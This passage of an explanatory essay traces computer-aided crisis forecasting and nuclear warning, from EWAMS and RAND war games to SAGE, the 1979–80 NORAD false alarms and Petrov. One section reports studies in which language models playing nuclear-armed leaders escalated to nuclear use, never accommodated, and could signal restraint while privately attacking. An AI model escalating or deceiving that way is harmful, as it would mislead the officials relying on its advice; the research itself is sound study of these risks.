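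As Kun summarises it, Recht's test is that a problem suits this treatment only if its objective is unambiguous, measurable and stable over time. The people concerned must also agree that a mathematical solution is good enough, and someone must be able to state the problem as one of optimisation. Recht thinks moral values and experienced judgement should decide the rest. In the abstract of a talk at the University of Chicago, he described the same systems' results outside controlled settings as ranging from brittle to absurd.

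The airlift passes this test easily, because everyone involved wanted more tons of food and coal in Berlin. The basing study passes most of it, if one accepts the Air Force's aim. The hamlet ratings fail at the start, because "control" was ambiguous and the people in the hamlets had not agreed to anything.

Even a clear objective may not be enough to find the best option. Kun works on compilers, the programs that translate code into instructions for a machine. Speed and memory use are easy to measure, but compilers still rely on rules of thumb because searching for the best translation would take far too long.

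His main criticism of Recht is that computers are incidental to the book, since people could have made all the mistakes it describes with pencil and paper. That is true of the arms-race table and of Wohlstetter's reasoning about distances, but less true of Vietnam. Clerks could have averaged one hamlet's grades by hand in a minute, but eighteen grades for each of 12,000 hamlets come to more than 200,000 a month, and the Pentagon would hardly have asked for them without a machine to add them up.

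## Could computers foresee and rehearse international crises?

The hamlet ratings described a war already under way, but in the 1970s the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds experimental technology for the US military, paid for a computer system to warn officials before a crisis broke out. Other researchers built simulations in which people or programs could rehearse one. The forecasting systems have been much better at recognising trouble that had started than at foreseeing new trouble. The simulations let people explore what might happen, but nobody could tell how closely they resembled a real nuclear crisis.

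### Counting hostile acts

Nuclear crises had been too rare for anyone to find out statistically what leads to them. But smaller hostile acts happen every day, and in the 1960s the political scientist Charles McClelland began counting them at the University of Southern California. His coders read the *New York Times* and recorded who had done what to whom, in categories that a computer could count. Political scientists call such records event data.

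DARPA's Early Warning and Monitoring System (EWAMS) used McClelland's records, which went back to 1966. *Users Guide to the Early Warning and Monitoring System* (Davies and Bell, 1978) lists the system's 22 types of event. Ten are cooperative: yield, comment, consult, approve, promise, grant, reward, agree, request and propose. The other twelve are hostile: reject, accuse, protest, deny, demand, warn, threaten, demonstrate, reduce relations, expel, seize and use force.

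An analyst at a terminal chose two countries or regions and a period of time. The system then calculated five indicators:

- total activity, the number of events of all types;
- cooperative activity, the number of cooperative events;
- conflictual activity, the number of hostile events;
- tension, from 0 to 100, which rises as hostile events outnumber cooperative ones;
- uncertainty, from 0 to 1, which is low if nearly all the events are of one type and high if they are spread over many.

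In the second quarter of 1978, for example, the Soviet Union directed 63 events at the United States, and 32 of them were hostile, including 24 accusations. The guide gives the tension as 50.8, the percentage of events that were hostile.

Fourteen hostile events in a month might be alarming between two friendly countries and ordinary between two rivals. EWAMS therefore also gave the indicators as z-scores, which show how unusual a figure is for that pair of countries. A z-score is the difference between the new figure and the average of earlier ones, divided by their standard deviation, a measure of how much they vary.

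Suppose two countries exchange 2, 8, 4, 10 and 6 hostile events in five successive months. The average is 6 and the standard deviation about 2.8. If the sixth month brings 14 hostile events, its z-score is (14 − 6) / 2.8, or about 2.8, which is very unusual. Including the sixth month in the past data raises the average to 7.3 and the standard deviation to 3.9. If the seventh month then brings 16 hostile events, its z-score is only about 2.2, so it looks less unusual than the sixth although it was more hostile.

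The activity indicators also gave every event the same weight, so an invasion could count the same as an accusation. They depended heavily on how the coders divided up the news. On 1 September 1977, Britain and the United States warned Rhodesia not to reject a plan for transferring power to the black majority. The database records this joint warning twice, once for each country. In January 1977, the British foreign secretary had told the House of Commons that he feared armed Marxist intervention in Rhodesia. The coders entered this as a British warning to Rhodesia, although he was worried about what others might do there.

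### The example of Czechoslovakia

Early in 1968 the reforming communist Alexander Dubček became leader of Czechoslovakia, and his government soon relaxed censorship. On the night of 20 August, the Soviet Union and several of its allies invaded. Davies and Bell use that year as their first example. Their imaginary analyst asks for everything that the Soviet Union and Eastern Europe did to each other, and the system finds 297 events. It then displays the probability of a crisis for each month:

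| Month | Probability | Month | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | 0.18 | July | 0.80 |
| February | 0.18 | August | 0.65 |
| March | 0.23 | September | 0.23 |
| April | 0.48 | October | 0.18 |
| May | 0.65 | November | 0.18 |
| June | 0.23 | December | 0.18 |

The surviving copy of the guide is a poor scan in which many zeros look like eights. The figures of 0.18 may therefore be 0.10, and April's may be 0.40, but the pattern is the same either way.

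An officer who could have checked the system at the end of July would have seen a probability of 0.80, about three weeks before the tanks arrived. But at the end of May he would have seen 0.65, and no invasion came in June. If he had warned his superiors then, they might have listened to him less in July. June's figure of 0.23 would also have made it seem that the danger had passed. The figure for August, when the invasion came, was 0.65, the same as for May.

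One could defend the May figure by arguing that the crisis had begun by then and the invasion was its last stage. Soviet leaders were already putting heavy pressure on Dubček, and in June Soviet troops entered Czechoslovakia for military exercises. The twelve probabilities add up to about four, so if they were accurate, a year like this would contain about four months of crisis on average. Four months is plausible for a quarrel that lasted from spring to late summer, but far too long for an invasion. The system's builders would have to say beforehand whether "crisis" meant the quarrel or the invasion, because otherwise they could count almost any warning as correct.

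Davies and Bell say that hostile activity peaked in August, although the probability was higher in July. The hostility of earlier months may have raised the baseline against which August was measured, as in the z-score example above.

### Why a retrospective fit is not a forecast

Nobody saw these probabilities in 1968, because DARPA's contractors began writing the software in 1976. Davies and Bell explain that the probabilities came from retrospective tests of how a conflict indicator had fluctuated during past crises. Hopple (1978), in *Final Report of the Cross-National Crisis Indicators Project*, calls the forecasts "short-range, retrospective" and illustrates the development of the system's indicators with a graph of conflict between the Soviet Union and Czechoslovakia. So the builders were probably already looking at the events of 1968 when they worked out how to calculate the probabilities.

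Suppose an analyst studies ten past crises and notices that hostile events rose above 15 a month before eight of them. The rule "warn above 15" fits those eight cases because the analyst chose 15 after seeing what happened. To test the rule, he would have to fix it now and apply it to future events. At the end of 1978, Hopple still listed real-time testing among the tasks ahead.

The example also starts with an analyst who asks about the right part of the world, but an officer in 1968 would not have known where to look. Davies and Bell list 183 countries and other actors, which can form 16,653 pairs (183 × 182 / 2). If the system gave a false alarm for 1 per cent of the pairs each month, the officer would have about 167 false alarms a month to investigate. He could ignore pairs such as Bolivia and Nepal, but he would be using his own knowledge of politics to decide which alarms deserved attention.

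A government planning a surprise attack also has good reason to keep its behaviour out of the news. Germany invaded the Soviet Union in June 1941 without first making any demands, so a count of public threats would have given little warning. Hopple's project collected data on that invasion, the Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor, the start of the Korean War and the Cuban missile crisis.

### Why analysts made little use of it

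DARPA wanted EWAMS to be used at the National Military Intelligence Center, where officers kept a daily watch for trouble abroad. Computer Systems Management's *The Design and Transfer of Advanced Command and Control (C2) Computer-Based Systems* (1980), a contractor's report to DARPA, explains why the version the center received suited them badly. The system came without a user manual and used too many statistical terms. It did not reflect what an officer on watch needed to know, and it was hard to move to the center's own computer, which was already very busy. When a military analyst first tried the regional part of the system, he asked why he had to learn three-letter codes for every country when the armed forces already used two-letter ones.

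The Naval Postgraduate School in California also received the system. The programs ran well there, but nobody could adequately explain the statistical methods behind them when people at the school asked. According to Computer Systems Management, the products made little impact at first. The report also criticises demonstrations held in offices full of "bearded professors and disorganized papers", and recommends a setting more like a command centre.

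James Wittmeyer, who led the work behind this report, knew EWAMS well, having documented its software design in 1976. But DARPA was paying his company to find better ways of designing and delivering such systems, and he treated the trouble mainly as one of design and delivery. To decide whether a probability of 0.65 justified alerting a general, an officer needed to know how often earlier warnings at that level had been right. A better manual would not have given him that information.

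DARPA and its contractors persisted. According to *Cybernetic State*, the Max Planck Institute for the History of Science's description of historian Joy Rohde's research, the Defense Department's investment in the California work led to an automated conflict monitoring system in the White House by the early 1980s. This shows that the idea had powerful supporters, but not that presidents or their advisers acted on the system's output.

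### From EWAMS to today's forecasts

DARPA tried again in 2007 with the Integrated Crisis Early Warning System (ICEWS). By then software could code news stories, so the researchers could process millions of them. They aimed to forecast rebellions, insurgencies, ethnic or religious violence, domestic political crises and international crises in 29 countries of Asia and the Pacific. Sean O'Brien, who managed the programme, reported in 2010 that one of three competing teams, led by Lockheed Martin, had met DARPA's targets, which included being right at least 80 per cent of the time. DARPA tested the teams' models on years that had not been used to build them, so the results were much better evidence than the Czechoslovak example.

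Even so, accuracy of 80 per cent can mean very little when the event is rare. Suppose analysts follow 50 peaceful countries for 20 months, which gives 1,000 chances for a war to break out, and 20 wars do. Someone who always predicts peace is right 98 per cent of the time and never gives a warning. Now suppose a model gives these results:

| | War breaks out | No war |
|---|---|---|
| Model gives a warning | 14 | 98 |
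| Model gives no warning | 6 | 882 |

The model is right in 89.6 per cent of cases, so it is less accurate than the person who always predicts peace. It is far more useful, because it catches 14 of the 20 wars, but only one in eight of its 112 warnings is correct. Whether that is good enough depends on what people do with a warning. An aid agency might send an extra member of staff after each one, while a government that moved troops 112 times could cause a war itself. DARPA also set targets for the share of events a team caught and the share of its warnings that were correct.

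Researchers in Uppsala and Oslo run the Violence & Impacts Early-Warning System (VIEWS), which produces today's most prominent public forecasts. It predicts monthly deaths from armed conflict, by country and in grid squares about 55 kilometres wide. *The geometry of conflict* (2026) calls it the best open-source benchmark and compares it with ShapeFinder, a newer method that looks for earlier patterns of violence similar to the current one.

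One comparison covers the border between Kenya and Somalia in the first half of 2023. VIEWS predicted more than seven deaths in 19 grid squares and ShapeFinder in 8, but only 7 squares had that many, so at least 12 of the VIEWS predictions were wrong. The VIEWS map closely resembled a blurred map of the previous year's deaths. This is a single example from a paper that promotes ShapeFinder, so it is not enough to judge either system. But the resemblance illustrates a common problem with conflict forecasts, since recent violence is usually the best guide to where violence will happen next.

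A forecast has to beat the simple prediction that things will stay the same. *Dynamic Attention (DynAttn)* (2025) introduces another rival to VIEWS and tests its forecasts on the year from August 2024 to July 2025, when 77 countries had at least one death from conflict. Ukraine had by far the most, with 57,166. Israel and Palestine together had 17,427, the Democratic Republic of the Congo had 14,537, and Sudan, Russia and Mexico each had slightly more than 10,000. All of these places were already at war or suffering severe violence before the year began, so anyone who read the newspapers could have named them.

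The numbers would have been harder to predict because in August 2024 Ukrainian troops crossed into the Russian region of Kursk, moving part of the war onto Russian soil. The Ukrainian government had kept the plan secret, so a computer that learned from published reports would have found little sign of it.

The economists Hannes Mueller and Christopher Rauh call outbreaks in countries that have been peaceful for years the "hard problem" of conflict prediction. They found that the subjects of millions of newspaper articles help predict such outbreaks before anyone has been killed. The outbreaks are still so rare that most warnings of them will be false alarms. Yet these warnings would be the most useful, because governments already know about ongoing wars. A nuclear crisis between countries at peace would be even harder to predict, because there are fewer examples to learn from.

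### Simulations with people and programs

A simulation can be useful even if it does not predict events. A minister rehearsing a blockade may notice that she has no way to telephone the other side. *Moral Choices Without Moral Language* describes how rival war games at RAND in the 1950s differed in purpose. The mathematicians hoped to predict international politics by quantitative methods, while the social scientists used games to study how people exercise intuition and judgement. The quantitative approach became dominant during the Cold War.

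The Inter-Nation Simulation, which the political scientist Harold Guetzkow and his colleagues developed at Northwestern University in the late 1950s, combined human players with formulas. People played the leaders of invented countries and supplied the fear, friendship and bargaining that nobody knew how to put into a formula. In each round they divided their country's resources between consumer goods, arms and investment, and negotiated with one another. The formulas then determined the results. If a leader spent too much on arms, for example, her supporters became less satisfied and she was more likely to lose office.

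In the 1960s Charles and Margaret Hermann simulated the summer of 1914. They disguised the countries and chose players whose personalities resembled those of the historical leaders. Neither of their two runs ended in war. The simulation may have left out something that mattered, or Europe may have been unlucky in 1914. Two runs could not show which, and nobody can rerun the real summer of 1914 to see how often it ends in war.

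Raytheon built TEMPER (Technological, Economic, Military, and Political Evaluation Routine) for the Pentagon in the early 1960s. The program ran without human players and represented the Cold War as several dozen countries and groups of countries, each with goals. It repeatedly compared a country's situation with its goals and selected an action to narrow the gap. To run it, someone had to assign numbers to things such as one government's hostility towards another. Critics objected that many of these numbers were guesses, and Forrester's critics later made the same objection to his model of a city.

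People outside the armed forces also wanted such programs. New Books Network's summary of Fenwick McKelvey's *SimPolitics* (2026) describes how consultants, academics, programmers and peace activists built simulations from the 1960s to the late 1980s, some to win election campaigns and others to predict coups.

In the 1980s RAND built a war game for the Pentagon in which programs could play both superpowers. A human war game might take days and follow only one course, but programs could replay the same war many times with small changes. The programmers wrote rules for each side, and a simplified, invented one for the American side might be: "If the front in Germany is about to collapse and the allies agree, fire a few nuclear weapons at military targets." The team also created different possible leaderships, called Ivans for the Soviets and Sams for the Americans, so that one Ivan might take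 more risks than another.

Using several Ivans was honest, because nobody at RAND knew how Soviet leaders would behave in a nuclear war. An American plan that went badly against every Ivan was probably a poor one. But Americans had written all the Ivans, and the real Soviet leaders might not have resembled any of them. Paul Davis, the RAND analyst who led much of the work, wanted people to use it to explore many possible wars rather than to predict one.

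People could at least look up which rule had made a Sam or an Ivan fire. If they thought the rule was foolish, they could change it and play the war again. That is much harder with the programs researchers now use for the same purpose.

### Language models in simulated nuclear crises

Large language models are programs that learn to produce text from enormous amounts of it, and nobody writes rules telling them when to escalate. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two nuclear-armed countries that loosely resembled the Cold War superpowers. One country had better technology, and the other had stronger conventional forces and a leader who took risks.

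Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one against a copy of itself, which makes 21 games. The scenarios included threats to an alliance, competition for resources and fear of a first strike. A turn went as follows:

1. Each model produced an assessment of the situation and of its opponent.
2. It predicted the opponent's next move and stated how confident the prediction was.
3. It selected a public signal and a private action, which did not have to match. A model could announce restraint and attack.
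4. Both sides acted at the same time, so neither could wait to see what the other did.
5. Occasionally the game replaced an action with a more aggressive one, to represent an accident. Only the side that had the accident learned that it was one.

The models chose from 30 actions, ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear attack. Payne adapted the list from a 44-step "escalation ladder" that Herman Kahn published in 1965. The models saw the actions described in words, without numbers showing how severe they were.

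All 21 games involved nuclear signalling by at least one side, but accounts differ on how often the models used tactical nuclear weapons, the smaller ones meant for the battlefield. King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026) says that both sides signalled in 95 per cent of games and that tactical use was less common. On the same page, Payne says that 95 per cent of games saw tactical use and 76 per cent reached threats of strategic nuclear attack. Tom's Hardware's *AI chatbots used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of AI war games* agrees with Payne, counting 20 games with tactical use and three strategic strikes. Payne ran the study, so his figure is probably right. None of the models ever chose to surrender or accommodate the opponent, and threats led to further escalation more often than to retreat.

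Deadlines seemed to matter a great deal. Payne's percentages work out at these numbers of wins, leaving out the games that models played against themselves:

| Model | Without a deadline | With a deadline | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 8 of 12 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 | 6 of 12 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 | 4 of 12 |

GPT-5.2 was fairly restrained in games without a deadline, but with one it escalated sharply, in some games to the highest nuclear levels. A general who had tested it only without deadlines would have badly misjudged it. It won six of its eight games with a deadline and none of its four without one. If its six wins had fallen at random among the twelve games, the chance of none falling in those four would have been only about 3 per cent. But the games with deadlines also used different scenarios, which may account for part of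 the change.

The models behaved consistently in some ways. In an earlier study, Payne and Baptiste Alloui-Cros collected nearly 32,000 decisions from language models playing the prisoner's dilemma over many rounds. Google's models exploited cooperative opponents, OpenAI's stayed cooperative even when this made them lose, and Anthropic's adapted to the other player. Payne found striking parallels in the nuclear games, which makes it less likely that his results were pure chance. But the pattern disappeared when the games had a deadline, so it is a poor basis for trusting a machine in a crisis.

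It is much less clear what the games show about how people would behave. No people played in Payne's tournament for comparison, so the game itself may have encouraged escalation. Every game had a winner, and 86 per cent ended in a knockout. A player trying to win such a game has little reason to settle for an awkward compromise, which is how the Cuban missile crisis ended. The models also had no cities or families to lose.

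Human players have often been more careful. Reid Pauly studied the records of American political-military war games from the Cold War and found that the officials and experts taking part were very reluctant to use nuclear weapons. They had nothing real to lose either, though their colleagues were watching. In 2024, Max Lamparth and others compared national security experts with language models directly by giving both the same fictional crisis between the United States and China. Payne summarises the result as the models being significantly more aggressive. Lamparth and colleagues more cautiously reported considerable agreement overall, but said that the models could be more aggressive and that changes in the scenario strongly affected their choices.

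*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) extends this kind of testing to decisions about acquiring and controlling nuclear weapons. Such tests can show what a particular model does before an official relies on it. They cannot predict what a president would do, for the same reason that RAND's Ivans could not predict what the Soviet leadership would do. A programmer could read an Ivan's rules, but a language model's written reasons may not be what produced its choice. Payne had his models write down their assessments before acting, partly so that researchers could check whether those reasons influenced the decisions.

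Payne does not expect anyone to give these models control of nuclear weapons. In Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026), he says that people already use the models for decision support, where their advice shapes human strategists' discussions. A model could do harm in this role by leaving compromise off the list of options it drafts, because a tired official may not think to add it.

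### Rohde's argument about human agency

Joy Rohde thinks something like this happened long before language models. In "Pax Technologica", her December 2017 article on EWAMS, she argues that social scientists turned to computers because they doubted that human minds could produce reliable knowledge about foreign policy. According to the abstract on the Ford School of Public Policy's website, their enthusiasm for computing came to overshadow their commitment to human agency.

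Rohde's book *People of the Machine* extends the argument to other systems whose builders had meant to leave the decisions to people. In her account, the builders struggled to deliver what they had promised, and the Defense Department became more involved after the Vietnam War. The builders ended up with systems that replaced causes with correlation and understanding with prediction, which she thinks threatened democratic values.

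The original reports support much of this. Hopple says that DARPA's research in this area had moved from basic questions towards practical applications, but also that there was no genuine theory of crisis, only a collection of partial models. DARPA was therefore paying for crisis probabilities from people who could not yet explain crises. An officer who saw 0.80 on the screen would learn that he ought to worry, but not what the Soviet government wanted or what might change its mind. One planned use of EWAMS was to suggest which situations military analysts did and did not need to track. Analysts who followed such suggestions without question would no longer have been judging for themselves which situations deserved attention.

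But EWAMS also let analysts check its numbers by reading short descriptions of the events behind them. Anyone who did this for Rhodesia could have found the joint warning that the database counted twice. Early evidence also suggests that analysts resisted the system or found it unhelpful, and it was unlikely to weaken the judgement of people who didn't use it. They seem to have kept their independence partly because the software was so awkward.

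Guetzkow's simulation does not fit the pattern very well either, since human players made the decisions. RAND's automated players fit it better because they replaced people in the game, but they were meant to help analysts test their own plans. Rohde's claim about democracy is harder to support from these cases. Voters had never had much control over how intelligence officers watched for surprise attacks, even when the officers relied on secret paper files instead of computers.

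Rohde's argument may apply better to systems that people find easy to use. A language model answers in ordinary sentences and gives reasons, so officers have less cause to complain about codes and statistics and may feel less need to look at the evidence. Researchers could test this by giving two groups of officers the same reports from a simulated crisis, and giving one group a computer's forecast as well. If the officers with the forecast missed a warning that the others noticed in the reports, Rohde's worry would be justified.

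## What happened when nuclear warning was automated?

Intelligence officers could work without EWAMS, but nobody could watch the whole sky for bombers and missiles without computers. Premise 4 of the argument for the machine is that it can carry out a procedure faster than people can, and without interests of its own. The warning computers were faster, but several times they reported a nuclear attack that was not happening. People had to work out that the report was false, and usually did so within minutes by checking other sensors or using knowledge the computers did not have.

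### SAGE, the network against bombers

On 3 September 1949 an American aircraft landed in Alaska with filter paper that had collected radioactive debris east of Kamchatka. According to MIT Lincoln Laboratory's own history, only an atomic explosion could explain the amount of debris. The Soviet Union had tested its first atomic bomb. The laboratory was founded to design a defence against aircraft that might deliver more of them, and the result was SAGE, the Semi-Automatic Ground Environment.

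Until then, radar crews had telephoned their reports to a centre where others plotted them by hand. The Air Force thought this was too slow. The narrator of one of its films warns that fast bombers in a mass raid could be "in on us before we could determine their tracks" (transcript, Computer History Museum, 2017).

SAGE divided the country into sectors, each with a computer in a building called a direction center. An interception went roughly as follows:

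1. Radars sent their readings to the computer over telephone lines.
2. The computer combined the readings into tracks, showing where each aircraft was and where it was heading.
3. An operator watched the tracks on a screen. According to the Computer History Museum's *A SAGE Defense*, operators could point a light gun at an aircraft to request information about it or give it an identification number.
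4. If nobody could identify the aircraft as friendly, an officer assigned a fighter to it.
5. The computer calculated a course and sent it by radio to the fighter's autopilot.
6. The pilot took over once the target was within range of the fighter's own radar. As Pocket describes it, he then selected a weapon and fired, and after a quick evasive turn the autopilot flew him home.

The computer steered the fighter without anyone approving each turn, but people decided whether an aircraft was hostile and whether to shoot. This division was sensible because steering towards a moving target is a matter of calculation, and a pilot could see and correct a bad course. The Air Force also connected SAGE to Bomarc, a missile with no pilot, so in that case the last human decision came before the launch.

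The SAGE network eventually linked 23 sites in the United States and Canada. It never faced a real raid, but American and British bombers played the attackers in large exercises around 1960. The results, which stayed secret until the 1990s, suggested that the defences would have stopped no more than about a quarter of the bombers. By the time SAGE was fully operational in 1963, the main threat came from missiles, which it could not intercept.

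*We Defend Every Place*, by the historian Paul Edwards, describes how the Air Force gave computers a larger role over Laos in Operation Igloo White, which ran from 1967 to 1972. Aircraft scattered sensors disguised as twigs and animal droppings along the Ho Chi Minh Trail, the North Vietnamese supply route. When the sensors picked up engine noise or body heat, computers in Thailand worked out where the source was heading and guided jets to the spot. The computers could also release the bombs. The process normally took five minutes or less, and in most cases no American saw the target.

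The guerrillas learned to fool the sensors with bags of urine and tape recordings of trucks. An enemy has a strong reason to deceive any system that attacks whatever its sensors report. The Air Force claimed to have destroyed more than 35,000 trucks, but in 1971 a Senate subcommittee reported that the number claimed for the previous year was far higher than the number thought to be in all of North Vietnam. The computers had sped up the bombing but had not made it much easier to find trucks.

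### Launch on warning

A bomber crew can turn back if the warning that sent them was a mistake, but nobody can recall an intercontinental missile. The National Security Archive (2019), a research institute that publishes declassified documents, traces how American officials argued about this problem from the late 1950s. In 1960, planners at the National Security Council doubted that the United States should fire missiles solely because of a signal from a warning system.

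The case for launching on warning rested on the fixed positions of the American silos, which Soviet planners knew. Jerome Wiesner, a scientist who advised President Eisenhower, told him in 1959 that detecting Soviet missiles as they took off would give time to fire American ones before they were destroyed. Harold Brown, a former Secretary of the Air Force, argued in 1970 that the possibility of such a response would make attacking the silos risky and unattractive. On this view, being ready to launch on warning would prevent the attack, so no launch would be needed.

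From the early 1960s, the radars of the Ballistic Missile Early Warning System gave only about 15 minutes' warning of a missile attack. In the 1970s, satellites that detected the heat of a rocket's exhaust extended this to between 25 and 30 minutes, though a missile from a submarine near the coast might leave only three to seven. A 1975 RAND report estimated that Minuteman missiles would need about seven minutes to reach a high altitude after the president decided to launch them. With 15 minutes of warning, that would leave eight to confirm the attack, find the president and let him decide.

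Robert McNamara told a senator in 1961 that 15 minutes would be enough for all this. But according to a witness, he was furious when an Air Force general used launch on warning to justify a new satellite. He said the United States would never launch on warning while he was in office, even if it had to build 10,000 Minuteman missiles so that enough would survive an attack. Building that many would have been an enormously expensive way to gain time, but it was an alternative to deciding faster.

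William Odom, a military aide at the White House, criticised the policy on practical grounds in 1979. He thought the warning systems were not good enough to establish that an attack was under way. He also thought many American missiles would hit silos that the Soviet Union had already emptied, and that their explosions could destroy other American missiles arriving later. Another critique from the Carter administration was that a president could decide within minutes but should not have to.

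Brown was Secretary of Defense by then and supported adding the option to the war plan. Ronald Reagan's administration later said that the United States would not rely on it irrevocably but wanted to leave Soviet planners uncertain. Uncertainty may deter an attack without committing anyone to fire. But it depends on keeping missiles ready for immediate launch, which makes a false alarm more dangerous.

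### The moon and the test program

False alarms began almost as soon as the first warning radar started operating. In October 1960 the radar at Thule in Greenland picked up echoes from the moon, and its computer reported a missile attack. The designers had not allowed for echoes from anything so far away. According to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), people quickly understood that the report was false. In a story often told about that day, the Canadian deputy commander of NORAD, the joint American and Canadian air-defence command, asked where Khrushchev was. He was at the United Nations in New York, which made a Soviet attack seem unlikely, but the radar system could not take that into account.

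In *Questions From Your NMCC Visit* (1978), national security adviser Zbigniew Brzezinski told President Carter that there had been seven false alarms since the radars began operating in 1960. Each time, NORAD's commander had to say how confident he was that an attack was under way, and he reported "no" confidence.

On 3 October 1979 a radar on the west coast reported with high confidence that a submarine had fired a missile, which would land 150 nautical miles off Oregon. It had actually detected part of an old rocket falling out of orbit. Odom (1979), in *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning*, wrote that the duty officer at the Pentagon should technically have called a conference with Brzezinski, Brown and the country's senior general. The officers considered it but rightly departed from the procedure because a second radar had not detected a missile.

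Five weeks later, on 9 November, screens at NORAD and other command posts showed a massive Soviet attack. The National Security Archive puts the number of missiles at 1,400. NORAD had been testing software that simulated an attack, and the simulation crossed into the live warning display. NORAD's commander later admitted that nobody could reproduce exactly how this had happened. Press reports at the time wrongly blamed someone for loading the wrong training tape.

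The test data reached the live system for three minutes, according to the Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979*. In his explanation for the president, which Odom forwarded in *NORAD False Alarm* (1979), Brown said officers noticed anomalies within 60 seconds and judged the threat false in under six minutes. The Foundation says NORAD took eight minutes to formally conclude that no attack was under way. The satellites and radars had shown nothing. In the meantime, ten fighters had taken off, as had the aircraft from which a president would command a nuclear war, without the president on board.

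NORAD had earlier asked for a separate computer for such tests, but its superiors had refused for lack of money. *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by the GAO, which audits the government for Congress, says that the government afterwards spent $16 million on a separate test centre. The GAO also found that the Air Force and the Joint Chiefs of Staff had made NORAD use a standard military computer that was inadequate for its work. Budget-cutting and a preference for standard equipment had helped decide which computer NORAD used and how people tested it, even though the computer had no interests of its own.

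The Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, wrote privately to Carter that there should be no errors in such matters. Officials in Washington drafted a reply that called his message "inaccurate and unacceptable". Marshal Shulman, a State Department adviser, thought the draft insulting and warned that false alerts were not rare and that people had become complacent about them.

### The 46-cent chip

The next alarms, in 1980, had a simpler cause, a faulty chip that cost 46 cents. NORAD constantly tested its lines by sending other command posts messages in the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. The chip began replacing some of the zeros with twos. NORAD's own staff couldn't see the mistake because they had no display of what they were sending.

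The worst night was 3 June 1980. *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (Podvig, 2023) reconstructs a timeline from official documents that sometimes conflict. The Strategic Air Command (SAC) controlled the bombers and the land-based missiles.

| Time | Displays | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 2:25 a.m. | SAC's shows 2 missiles from submarines, then 200 | SAC probably telephones NORAD, whose sensors show no launch |
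| 2:27 | | SAC orders bomber and tanker crews to start their engines |
| 2:28–2:29 | SAC's clears | NORAD reports all clear; crews stop their engines but stay aboard |
| 2:31 | SAC's shows 2,020 intercontinental missiles | |
| 2:37 | The Pentagon's shows 200 missiles from submarines | |
| 2:39–2:40 | Shortly afterwards, one shows 220 missiles that have already landed | The Pentagon calls a conference of duty officers; NORAD judges the data false |
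| 2:49 | | The Pentagon calls a higher-level conference |
| 2:51 | | A command aircraft takes off in the Pacific |
| 2:54 | | NORAD formally reports that there is no threat |
| 2:57–2:58 | | The conference and then SAC's alert end |

Senators Gary Hart and Barry Goldwater investigated the false alerts for the Senate and reported their findings in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (1980). They found that officers at every command post had realised within minutes that the data were wrong. The officers gave three reasons: no sensor had detected a missile, the numbers did not change as they would in a real attack, and different command posts saw different numbers.

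Three days later NORAD ran its computers in the same configuration to find the fault, and the false missiles appeared again. SAC sent its crews to start their engines again, although NORAD had warned the system's users. SAC kept the crews on alert for 13 minutes after the officers' conference had ended. Wohlstetter and colleagues had recommended a low threshold for getting bombers off the ground because crews could land again. That reasoning makes SAC's first reaction fairly easy to defend, but it is harder to see why the crews needed to stay ready so long the second time.

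Hart and Goldwater concluded that the system as a whole had worked properly, because its "human part" had corrected the machines and prevented anything irrevocable. Podvig is less impressed, because officers who could see from the satellites and radars that nothing was happening still gave great weight to a screen of random numbers. Hart and Goldwater say the Pentagon called the higher-level conference to end the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no threat. Podvig finds this too generous, since people could have ended the incident much earlier.

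Both are partly right. Nobody came close to ordering a launch, and it would be unfair to call the night a near-war. But although officers recognised the alert as false within a few minutes, they took 33 minutes to end it and the procedures it had started, which is longer than an intercontinental missile takes to arrive.

The officers also had plenty of practice. In 1979 they held 1,544 routine conferences about events such as unusual heat readings or a change in a sensor's position, and another 78 about possible threats to North America. That comes to more than four a day. Practice helps people recognise a false signal, but it could also lead them to dismiss a real one. Hart and Goldwater worried about this and asked whether the officers could have handled a real attack if an enemy had first fed stray data into the system.

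NORAD changed the format of its test messages, installed a display of what it was sending and added checks to its software. SAC told its duty officers that, under most conditions, they should compare NORAD's data with data from the sensors before alerting the crews. But Brown told Carter that the chip had not failed again in tests, and that some unrelated fault might cause another false alert. Podvig notes that replacing zeros with twos does not explain why one display had shown 9,000 missiles on 28 May. In 1985, the GAO reported that NORAD had dealt with the known problems but that false events had continued.

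Sources disagree on the date of the best-known anecdote about these alarms. Robert Gates, later Secretary of Defense, wrote that Odom woke Brzezinski at three in the morning to report 250 Soviet missiles, then 2,200. Brzezinski was about to call the president when Odom rang again to say that other warning systems showed nothing. The National Security Archive's 2012 account dates the call to November 1979, but Podvig connects it with the alarm of 3 June 1980, which did take place at that hour.

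### Stanislav Petrov

On 26 September 1983 the Soviet Union's satellite warning system reported that the United States had launched a Minuteman missile, and then four more. UPI (2019) calls the incident perhaps the most famous of the near misses. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty at the command centre near Moscow that received the satellites' data. The usual explanation is that a satellite registered sunlight reflecting off high clouds as the flame of a rocket.

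Petrov told his superiors that the alarm was false. By his own account, he took about five minutes to decide and could not be sure he was right until the time for the missiles to arrive had passed. He later explained that the satellite system was new and he did not trust it, that ground radars had not confirmed the launches, and that he thought nobody would start a nuclear war with only five missiles. The last reason depends on knowing what an attack would be for, which the system was not designed to assess.

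Accounts differ on how much depended on Petrov. Popular ones often say that he saved the world. In 2006, Russia's mission to the United Nations replied that no single person could have started or prevented a nuclear war, because a decision to launch required confirmation from several systems. Petrov did not control any missiles, and officers above him would have seen that the radars were clear. Podvig also says that the story is more complicated than the popular version.

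But Petrov's report may still have mattered. Soviet forces had shot down a South Korean airliner three weeks earlier, and relations with the United States were very bad. If he had called the attack real, his superiors would have had to consider it with only minutes left. That could have been dangerous even if they would probably have waited for the radars. He seems to have removed one risk of war, though war might not have followed otherwise.

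### Why most alarms are false

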